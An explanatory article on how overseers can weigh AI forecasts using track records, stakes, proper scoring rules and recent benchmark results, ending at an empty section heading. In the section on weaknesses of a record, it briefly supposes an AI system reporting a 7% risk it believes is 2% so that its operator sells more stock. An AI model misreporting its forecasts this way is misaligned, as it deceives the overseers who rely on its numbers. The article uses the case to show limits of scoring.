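# Track records, stakes and how far to trust AI forecasts

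## What are a track record and a stake?

A forecast is a probability, stated in advance, that an event will happen. Question resolution is the later ruling on whether it did. AI systems now forecast inflation, disease outbreaks and armed conflict, and the best of them probably match the most accurate human forecasters on at least one benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). An overseer is the person or institution that receives a forecast and has to decide how far to act on it.

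Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system how likely its supplier of an anaesthetic is to miss next month's delivery, and the system answers 7%. Back-up stock costs $10,000 and would prevent a shortage costing $200,000, so buying it is worthwhile if the chance of a missed delivery is above 5%. The group should buy if it relies on the AI's forecast. But the purchasing manager would put the chance at 2%, based on years of deliveries from this supplier. If the group takes a weighted average, with weight w on the AI's forecast and 1 − w on the manager's, the result is 7w + 2(1 − w) per cent. This is above 5% only when w is above 0.6, so the decision depends at least as much on w as on the AI's forecast.

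Waiting for the delivery date doesn't settle much, because the 7% forecast is compatible with both a missed delivery and a punctual one. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) points out that a single outcome cannot falsify a probability. We need some other basis for giving the forecast weight, and the two main candidates are the forecaster's track record, which is how well it has done before, and its stake, which is what it stands to lose now.

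A track record is the set of a forecaster's past forecasts with their outcomes and scores. It is reliable only if it is complete and unaltered, since whoever keeps it can delete bad forecasts or change a probability after the outcome is known. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes one remedy. Each AI agent posts a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts on a public blockchain before a deadline, then reveals the forecasts, and a program checks that they match the fingerprint.

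A stake is money, credits or other value that a forecaster loses if its forecast scores badly. When the forecaster is an AI system, the loss usually falls on its operator, but the system can also learn from it. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) reports experiments in which language models learned from their payouts how much to wager on each question. Each model's wager then served as its weight in a combined forecast. A model that expects to do worse than the others should wager little or nothing. Prediction markets, where traders buy and sell claims on events, turn stakes into a price instead. A credence market is any market or wagering scheme whose price or stake-weighted average people read as a probability.

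A track record and a stake are both ways of setting w. A record is evidence about earlier questions that anyone can check, while a stake concerns the current question and can reflect things only the forecaster knows, such as what a good source inside the supplier has said. Both need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. A record is a collection of these numbers, and the same kind of number determines how much of a stake the forecaster keeps.

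### The Brier score

The most common rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − x)²

A record's score is the average of the scores on its questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The AI's 7% would score 0.0049 if the anaesthetic arrives and 0.8649 if it does not. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

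Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the rule for weather forecasts after half a century of argument over how to score them. The original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice the modern ones. The worry was that forecasters who know the scoring method start "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will be.

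A scoring rule that removes this temptation is called proper: a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose the forecaster believes the event has probability q and reports p. It expects to score (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

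q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report p appears only in the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so forecasters get their lowest expected score only by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a score of 0.16 if they report 0.8 and 0.20 if they round up to 1.

The proof shows that a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes, even if it is badly informed. The leftover term q(1 − q) is the part of the score that even a perfectly informed forecaster cannot avoid. The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about its expected score.

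Many natural-looking scoring rules fail the test. One awards the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the guide to scoring on a large forecasting platform, uses a fair die to show the problem. The chance of a six is about 17%, but under this rule a forecaster scores higher on average by answering 5% (0.80) than by answering 17% (0.72), and higher still by answering 0%.

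Specialists can also mistake an improper score for a proper one. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced a more readable scale for ForecastBench, the benchmark that their institute runs. The score is one minus the square root of the Brier score, times 100%. They first described it as strictly proper, but readers pointed out that it is not. On a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which rewards answers of 0% or 100%. The practical harm to the benchmark is slight, because it takes the square root only after averaging over hundreds of questions, and with just ten independent questions the best report is already very close to the truth. It would be a real problem for an overseer who applied the scale to each question separately.

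### The logarithmic score

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln p if the event happens, ln(1 − p) if it does not

A higher log score is better, and the maximum is 0. The log score is also strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

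The log score differs from the Brier score mostly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score from −0.01 to −0.001 if the event happens and worsens it from −4.6 to −6.9 if it doesn't. The Brier scores for those two misses are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998. A forecast of 0% on an event that then happens has a log score of minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays there however many later forecasts succeed. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through 64 forecasts in which two of the eight events with a forecast of 0% happened anyway. The set has a respectable Brier score of 0.199 but an average log score of minus infinity.

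Whether the Brier score or the log score suits an overseer better depends on the decisions it faces. Gneiting and Raftery discuss Mark Schervish's result that every proper score corresponds to a set of weights on decision thresholds, like the hospital's 5%. The Brier score weights all thresholds between 0 and 1 equally. The log score weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), so mistakes around 5% count about five times as heavily as mistakes around 50%. This is a reason to prefer the log score for rare disasters, if the overseer can accept that a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens will outweigh everything else in the record.

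### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes two different abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events with a forecast of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score accordingly. Group the N forecasts by stated probability. In group k there are n_k forecasts of p_k, and the events happened with frequency o_k; over the whole set they happened with frequency o, the base rate. Then

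Brier score = o(1 − o) + (1/N) Σ n_k (p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − o)²

or, in words, uncertainty plus calibration error minus discrimination. (The forecasting literature calls the last two "reliability" and "resolution".) The uncertainty term belongs to the questions and is the same for everyone who answers them.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the decomposition more simply by using a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. Calibration error is how much the score improves with recalibration. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than a constant forecast of the base rate.

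Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. Someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, since it rained on 30% of those occasions. Two invented rivals both pick out the same five occasions as the wetter ones, and all three rainfalls come among those five. One rival answers 60% for these five and 0% for the others, and the other answers 90% and 10%.

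| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 60% or 0% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The first forecaster is calibrated but useless, because a farmer deciding whether to cover the hay would get the same advice on all ten occasions. The third is badly overconfident but still scores better than the first, because its forecasts carry information about which occasions will be wet. Its fault is also easier to fix. An overseer who notices that "90%" from this source means 60% can make the substitution and get the second forecaster's score, whereas no relabelling of a constant 30% can distinguish wet occasions from dry ones. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau had the same kind of fixable fault. In a longer series of 85 forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed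 only about half of the forecasts between 80% and 100%, compared with 7% of those in the lowest band.

Ten forecasts can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few to estimate the terms. When forecasts are split into many groups with few in each, the observed frequencies are mostly noise, and Siegert notes that recalibrating on them leads to overfitting.

### From a score to an edge

How good an average Brier score is depends on the events being forecast. If they happen 2% of the time, a constant answer of 2% earns 0.0196, slightly better than a score of 0.02. On tosses of a fair coin, nobody can expect to beat 0.25. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an early example of a misleadingly high score. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of a series of experimental tornado forecasts had been correct. Tornadoes are so rare that a forecaster with no skill could reach such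 a figure by always answering "no tornado".

For this reason, raw scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. An 80% forecast earns the same score whether the best team in a league is playing the worst or the two sides are evenly matched, and an election with one candidate counts as much as a close race. Bo and colleagues add that forecasters choose subjects they know and questions that look easy, so their average scores overstate their skill. Comparing forecasters only on questions they all answered would solve this, but the shared set shrinks as more forecasters are added, and a financial analyst who covers carmakers has no questions in common with one who covers telecoms.

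The carmaker problem is severe for AI forecasters, because new models keep arriving and old questions have already resolved. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that ForecastBench's raw ranking worked while people and models all answered the same questions, but stopped working once they did not. The superforecasters there (people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments) gave their answers in mid-2024, and the AI systems now answer entirely different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is therefore partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but it is right on this point, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat itself.

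The usual fix is to score a baseline on the same questions and subtract the forecaster's average Brier score from the baseline's. The difference is the forecaster's edge, which is positive when the forecaster did better. Suppose the baseline is a market price of 0.60 and an AI system forecasts 0.80. If the event happens, the system scores 0.04 and the market 0.16, so the edge is +0.12. If it does not happen, the system scores 0.64 and the market 0.36, so the edge is −0.28.

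The propriety formula shows why subtraction helps. If the event's actual probability is q, the market price b and the forecast p, the unavoidable term q(1 − q) occurs in both expected scores and cancels:

expected edge = (b − q)² − (p − q)²

The edge then depends on whether the forecast or the price is closer to the truth. In the example, the two tie at q = 0.70, and the system has a positive expected edge only if the actual probability is higher than that. The edge also remains strictly proper, since the forecaster's report can't change the baseline's score. Dividing by the baseline's score to get a percentage improvement generally makes the measure improper, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting shrinks as independent forecasts accumulate.

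The choice of baseline matters a good deal, and the base rate, which is the easiest to use, is often too weak. Siegert compares a computer forecast of European summer temperatures with two reference forecasts, using an error score in degrees where lower is better. The computer forecast scores 0.138, the long-run distribution of temperatures scores 0.22, and a simple rule that starts from last summer's temperature scores 0.18. The computer forecast's apparent advantage over the simple rule is only about half its advantage over the long-run distribution. Metaculus publishes one score that compares a forecaster with an even spread of probability over the possible answers, and another, the Peer score, that compares the forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. A forecaster can do well on the first by knowing what everyone knows.

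A market price is usually the hardest baseline to beat. A model that copies the price gets a respectable Brier score but has an edge of zero over the market. Bastani and colleagues found that when ForecastBench put market prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A copied price is still useful to an overseer who has no access to the original, but it deserves no weight from one who can look it up.

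*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculates ForecastBench's market questions this way. On the 57 of their questions that had resolved, the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, an edge of about 0.017 for the superforecasters. The size of an edge also depends on the date of the market price. Over some 3,200 questions, the price on the day forecasts were due scored 0.0767 and the price from about ten days earlier scored 0.0843, so using the older price makes any forecaster's edge look about 0.008 bigger.

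ForecastBench's ranking subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions on its tournament board, that estimate is the market's Brier score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulations, as Dominus reports them, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for the raw Brier ranking. The adjustment is well worth making, but a forecaster's edge still depends partly on the questions. Dominus also found that the average entrant did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 1. The difference was about twice the superforecasters' whole margin.

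### Three weaknesses of a record

Even a correctly computed edge may come from too short a record. In the example of 0.80 against 0.60, the measured edge differs by 0.40 depending on the outcome, while a good AI system's real edge over a busy market is probably 0.01 to 0.03. A newly released model has no resolved forecasts, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 of them if the forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 percentage points.

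Forecasters and their operators can also game a record. An operator may enter many systems and advertise the luckiest, or choose questions on which a weak baseline is easy to beat. Proper scoring protects against misreporting only while the score is the main thing at stake. Suppose the operator of the hospital's AI system also sells back-up anaesthetic. If the system's actual estimate is 2%, answering 7% worsens its expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Even if the operator has to pay $1,000 for every full point of Brier score, the expected penalty is only $2.50, while a sale brings in $10,000.

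It also matters which kinds of questions the forecaster earned its record on. Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come automatically from data series such as share prices, inflation rates and counts of riots. Even if a system had a long, honest record and a solid edge on all of these, the hospital would still have to guess how much of that skill extends to one supplier of one drug.

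## What do the records of AI forecasters show today?

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but hardly any have shown they can beat a market price. Most of the evidence comes from two public records. Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and people answer the same new questions, and ForecastBench compares new AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024.

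### Bots against professionals

FutureEval is Metaculus' series of tournaments for AI forecasting bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the spring 2026 season had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros"), whom Metaculus picks for their records on its platform, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

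Metaculus then compares two teams. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened, and h is the probability that the human team gave to it. Suppose the bots say 60% and the Pros say 75%. The bots score −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. This is an edge, measured with the log score and with the Pros as the baseline. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

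| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (implied by the p-value) |

The Pros clearly won three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. But by Spring 2026 the gap had almost closed. The intervals for Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 are far apart, so this improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

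*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The implied interval is wide enough that either team could be ahead by about six points, so the result doesn't prove that they are equally good. The change from spring to summer could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

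The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins, as Metaculus notes. The bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numeric ones, although these samples are small. Parity holds only for a team of a few selected bots; in the summer, a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Individual Pros still have a slight advantage over individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did so in the summer.

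### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots and has about fifty questions a season. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that two humans finished ahead of a bot from the start-up Preseen in spring 2026. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer, which was the first time an AI had won the Cup.

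This is weaker evidence than FutureEval because, with fifty questions and a large field, the winner needs luck as well as skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a week before the summer season ended, bots held five of the top ten places, but humans were second and third. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thinks such results are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

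Rankings in the Cup can also mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. A basic bot that Metaculus ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus' own analyses, shows that it was only 33rd among the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. The next result will come after Metaculus closes the current Cup on 1 January 2027.

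The winning systems also differ from the chatbots that most people use. The bot that won FutureEval's spring season runs several research tools in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. The best bot that only gave a model some news and a fixed prompt came 18th out of 173. A year earlier, a bot of this kind came second. On Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, a leaderboard for models with a fixed prompt, Claude Opus 5 scores 15.92. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11.79, barely more than the 11.27 of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind specialised systems. An overseer who asks a chatbot for a forecast shouldn't assume that it matches the specialised systems' record.

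### ForecastBench and the parity finding

Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round are dataset questions, the automatic ones about subjects such as share prices and riots. The other half are market questions, which come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The research group Epoch AI points out that the models can't have learned the outcomes in training, because nobody knows them when the models answer.

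The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, considers market questions the better test of human-like skill. These questions often concern one-off events that call for judgment, while dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates, which language models do well.

ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment for dataset questions depends on how well forecasters in general did on each one. For market questions on the main leaderboard, it is the market's own Brier score on the day forecasts were due, so an entrant's adjusted score is its edge over that price with the sign reversed. The leaderboard then puts this on the square-root scale described earlier, under the name "Brier Index", where higher is better:

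Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(A − edge))

Here A is the average Brier score of the market price across all resolved questions. It was 0.0769 in August 2026, so the superforecasters' edge of 0.0173 gave them an index of 75.6.

The value of A changes as more questions resolve, so indexes from different dates are hard to compare. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and edge had not changed. The index fell because the newer questions were harder for the market.

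In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis of equal accuracy. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard for dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

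"Indistinguishable" covers different cases. With a p-value of 0.41, the data hardly favour either side, while with a p-value of 0.14 they lean towards the humans, but not strongly enough to rule out luck. The institute says that its results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping confidence intervals fit parity better than they fit AI outperformance. It also warns that extrapolating from the superforecasters' 2024 answers becomes less reliable over time.

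### Good Judgment's objection

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, gives this last caveat much more weight in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity finding. AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also objects that some of the "market" questions are really about data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

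These objections are reasonable. The adjustment compares the superforecasters with the market of 2024 and the AI systems with the market of 2026. This is unfair to the AI systems if market prices have become more accurate, because the same edge is then harder to achieve, and unfair to the humans if prices have become less accurate. Dominus checked whether the humans had been lucky in their mix of close and one-sided questions, and found that correcting for this changes their edge by only 0.0006.

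The claim that the superforecasters worked alone also needs qualifying, because the benchmark uses the median of 39 people's forecasts, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. A reader of Bastani and colleagues' 2025 update on ForecastBench made the opposite complaint, that it was unfair to compare a single model with a crowd.

FutureEval is the best check on Good Judgment's objection, because its Pros forecast new questions each season and can discuss them. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead over the bots as evidence for its view, but the spring result that Metaculus published in September showed that most of that lead had gone. Two live comparisons in 2026 have found no significant difference between a team of top humans and a team of top bots, so the case for parity would be fairly good even without ForecastBench.

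A new superforecaster round would help settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute announced one for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December.

### Would copying the price do as well?

Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems may be repackaging market prices. It cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but no better. In its written reasoning, the system listed market trackers among its starting points.

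Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is the rate cut of September 2025, when their forecast was 100% and the market's was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence, because going from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 when the cut happens, and one correct forecast of 100% can't show whether the forecasters had insight or were overconfident.

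Dominus' analysis of ForecastBench from August 2026 is much more informative. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, and Dominus began by working out what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. Submitting the price from the due date itself would give an edge of exactly zero and a Brier Index of 72.26. The older price is less accurate by 0.0076 Brier points, so submitting it gives

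100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93

About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard (204 of 273) scored no better than they would have by repeating the number they were given.

Some of these entries may just have been unlucky, so Dominus also ran a significance test on the 527 entries, on or off the leaderboard, that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus repeatedly drew random samples from each entry's questions to see how much its average edge depended on which questions it got. Among 527 entries, a few will look skilled by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

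Two entries beat the market before the correction: Cassi's system, by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median, by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). Dominus calculates that luck alone would produce about two such results, but argues that the uncorrected results are still worth reporting because other people had singled out these two entries before the test. This argument is weaker for Cassi than for the superforecasters, because the institute had named Cassi's system for already being at the top of the same leaderboard, and luck could have helped it get there.

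The 442 entries did worse than the price on the due date, but the entrants were given an older price. Dominus therefore overstates the result slightly in describing them as doing worse than the price they were handed. An entrant that copied the older price perfectly would fall about 0.008 short of the due-date price and could be among the 442. The due-date price is still the right comparison for an overseer who can look up the current price. The count of 204 out of 273 does use the older price, so it is fair to say that most entries added nothing to what they were given.

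It's harder to tell how the entries arrived at their forecasts. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts that correlated above 0.95 with the market price, and one highly ranked anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its questions. Such a system might be copying the price in its prompt or looking up a newer one. It might also have reached the same answer independently, especially since half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where most competent forecasters would agree. External teams do not publish their prompts, so readers can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. The superforecasters also saw the older prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning.

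The evidence is clearer for the models that ForecastBench runs itself, because it tests them on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, about what a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The price was clearly responsible for most of their apparent skill, but they would have scored even higher by submitting it unchanged as their forecast. This experiment did not include the specialised systems at the top of the leaderboard, which may use prices more sensibly.

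### Parity with people and an edge over prices

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful if it contains information the price lacks, because an overseer could combine the two and do better than with the price alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, tests for this over 25 ForecastBench rounds. It finds that frontier models add almost no information, and that the amount has not grown as the models have become larger. The superforecasters added at least ten times as much, although only one round of their forecasts was available. The preprint came out in June, about two weeks before Cassi's system first overtook the superforecasters on market questions, so it may be out of date for the best systems.

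According to Alexander's July essay, however, founders of forecasting companies say privately that their systems make money by trading. Steady profits would be good evidence that the systems' forecasts are more accurate than market prices, but nobody outside these companies can check the claims.

Public successes often come against easier baselines. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (2026), Roberts reports that an AI system from Samaya beat Wall Street's earnings estimates 40 times out of 50. That is far too many wins to be luck, but companies usually report earnings slightly above analysts' estimates, so a system could win many of these contests just by guessing a little higher. Beating analysts also does not show that the system could beat the share price.

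AI forecasters can match top humans without having a proven edge over the market, because top humans only just beat the market. The market prices in ForecastBench may even be relatively easy to beat, since Manifold's traders use play money and Metaculus publishes a crowd forecast rather than a price. A busy market with real money is probably harder to beat.

How useful parity is to an overseer therefore depends on whether a good market price is available. On a Federal Reserve decision, these records give little reason to move away from the market price because an AI system disagrees. No market covers one hospital group's anaesthetic deliveries, so a forecaster as good as the Pros could be very useful there, if its skill extends to such questions. The records also cover mostly short-range events. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May, and Cassi's leading entry dates from 10 May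 2026, so the resolved questions behind its August score were at most about three months old.

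## How does a track record become a weight?

An overseer with several forecasts has to decide how much weight to give each one, as the hospital did when it chose w. All the rules below give more weight to forecasters with better records, but some react much faster than others. A rule that reacts too strongly can do worse than a simple average, which ignores the records.

### Bayesian averaging

Bayesian averaging usually starts with equal weights. When a question resolves, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The combined forecast for the next question is the weighted average of the individual forecasts.

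Suppose two forecasters start with equal weight. The first gives each of five events a probability of 0.8, the second gives each 0.5, and all five happen. Each event multiplies the ratio of their weights by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. After five events the ratio is 1.6⁵, or about 10.5, so the first forecaster has 10.5/11.5 = 91% of the weight. If they give 0.8 and 0.5 again on a sixth question, the combined forecast is 0.77.

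The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores, so Bayesian averaging inherits the log score's severity. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens loses all its weight for good. (The wealth of bettors who stake in proportion to their beliefs follows the same update.)

When the event is rare, a single outcome can dominate the weights. Suppose the hospital starts with equal weights, and each month the AI system forecasts a 7% chance of a missed delivery and the purchasing manager forecasts 2%. One missed delivery multiplies the ratio of the system's weight to the manager's by 3.5, which raises the system's weight to 78%. Each punctual delivery multiplies that ratio by only 0.93/0.98, so it would take 17 of them to bring the system's weight back below the 60% at which the hospital stops buying back-up stock.

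Bayesian averaging is exactly right if one of the forecasters is stating the true probabilities and we just don't know which. Usually none of them is, and the rule then comes to put too much weight on whoever is slightly ahead. In FutureEval's spring season, the bot team averaged −2.51 against the Pros on 63 yes-or-no questions. Starting from equal weights, Bayesian averaging would have given the Pros e^(63 × 0.0251) ≈ 4.9 times the bots' weight, or 83% of the total. Yet Metaculus found no significant difference between the teams over all 99 questions.

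### Multiplicative weights

A more general rule lets the overseer choose how fast the weights move:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

Here the loss is any score where lower is better, and η (eta) is the learning rate. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) proves that Bayesian averaging is the special case where η = 1 and the loss is the negative log score. With the Brier score and η = 1.05, the forecaster who said 0.8 five times would have 75% of the weight instead of 91%.

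The rule is popular because it comes with a guarantee. Regret is the rule's total loss minus the total loss of the forecaster who turns out to have been best. For T questions, N forecasters and losses between 0 and 1, a suitable choice of η ensures that

regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

The proof follows the sum of the weights, without rescaling them. If each forecaster starts at 1/N, the final sum is at least the best forecaster's own weight, (1/N) exp(−η × best total loss). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that the sum is also at most exp(−η × rule's total loss + η²T/8). Putting the two together gives

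regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A low learning rate makes the first term large because the rule shifts weight to the best forecaster slowly, while a high one makes the second term large because the weights change too much in response to luck. The sum of the two terms is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives the bound above.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent chose to cause trouble. Since the bound grows with the square root of T, the regret per question shrinks towards zero, but slowly. With ten forecasters and 350 questions the bound is 0.057 per question, and getting it down to 0.01 takes about 11,500 questions.

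The Brier score allows a better bound because its curvature makes averaging forecasts beneficial. With η = 1/2, total regret is at most 2 ln N, regardless of the number of questions. For ten forecasters that is 4.6 points, or 0.013 per question over 350 questions. This is still about as big as the edge a good AI system might have over a busy market, so the rule could stay within the bound and still lose the whole edge.

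The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the best forecaster is any good. If all ten forecasters are very bad, the rule will only do nearly as well as the best of them. It also doesn't ensure that the best forecaster so far will stay the best, which is a serious problem when developers release new models every few months. Among the bots that Metaculus runs with a fixed prompt, o3 was the clear winner in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 it was fourth.

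One remedy is the Share algorithm, which *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) describes alongside the basic rule. After each round, the algorithm adds up the weight that forecasters have lost and gives every forecaster a fixed fraction of that total. This keeps each weight far enough above zero that a forecaster who improves doesn't need hundreds of questions to recover.

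### Cooke's classical model

These two rules adjust the weights as questions resolve, so they don't help if the important question is the first one or won't resolve for decades. In the 1980s the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method for such cases called the classical model. Experts first answer seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. Their weights on the real question depend on how well they did.

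For each unknown quantity, the experts usually give three values, which they think it has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analyst then computes an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and a calibration score for each expert. The calibration score is a p-value, which *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines as the level at which we would falsely reject the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities were accurate.

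For example, on 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below their 5% value, nine between that value and their median, nine between their median and their 95% value, and one above that. An expert whose counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5 gets about 0.0001.

Hanea and Nane explain in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that an expert's weight depends on the product of their calibration and information scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Calibration can differ between experts by a factor of thousands and information usually differs much less, so calibration mostly determines how much weight each expert gets.

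*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, by Colson and Cooke, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015. Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study when scored on the same seed questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke then set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest. Performance weights still beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. They did so because their ranges were much narrower, although equal weights were better calibrated.

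Cooke has an interest in the method's success, so tests by other people are valuable. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one seed question at a time. The model's score dropped considerably, and it no longer clearly beat equal weights. That drop weakens the case for the classical model, but the model probably still has an advantage where experts vary widely in quality, as they did in the 33 studies, where Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

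### The Good Judgment Project

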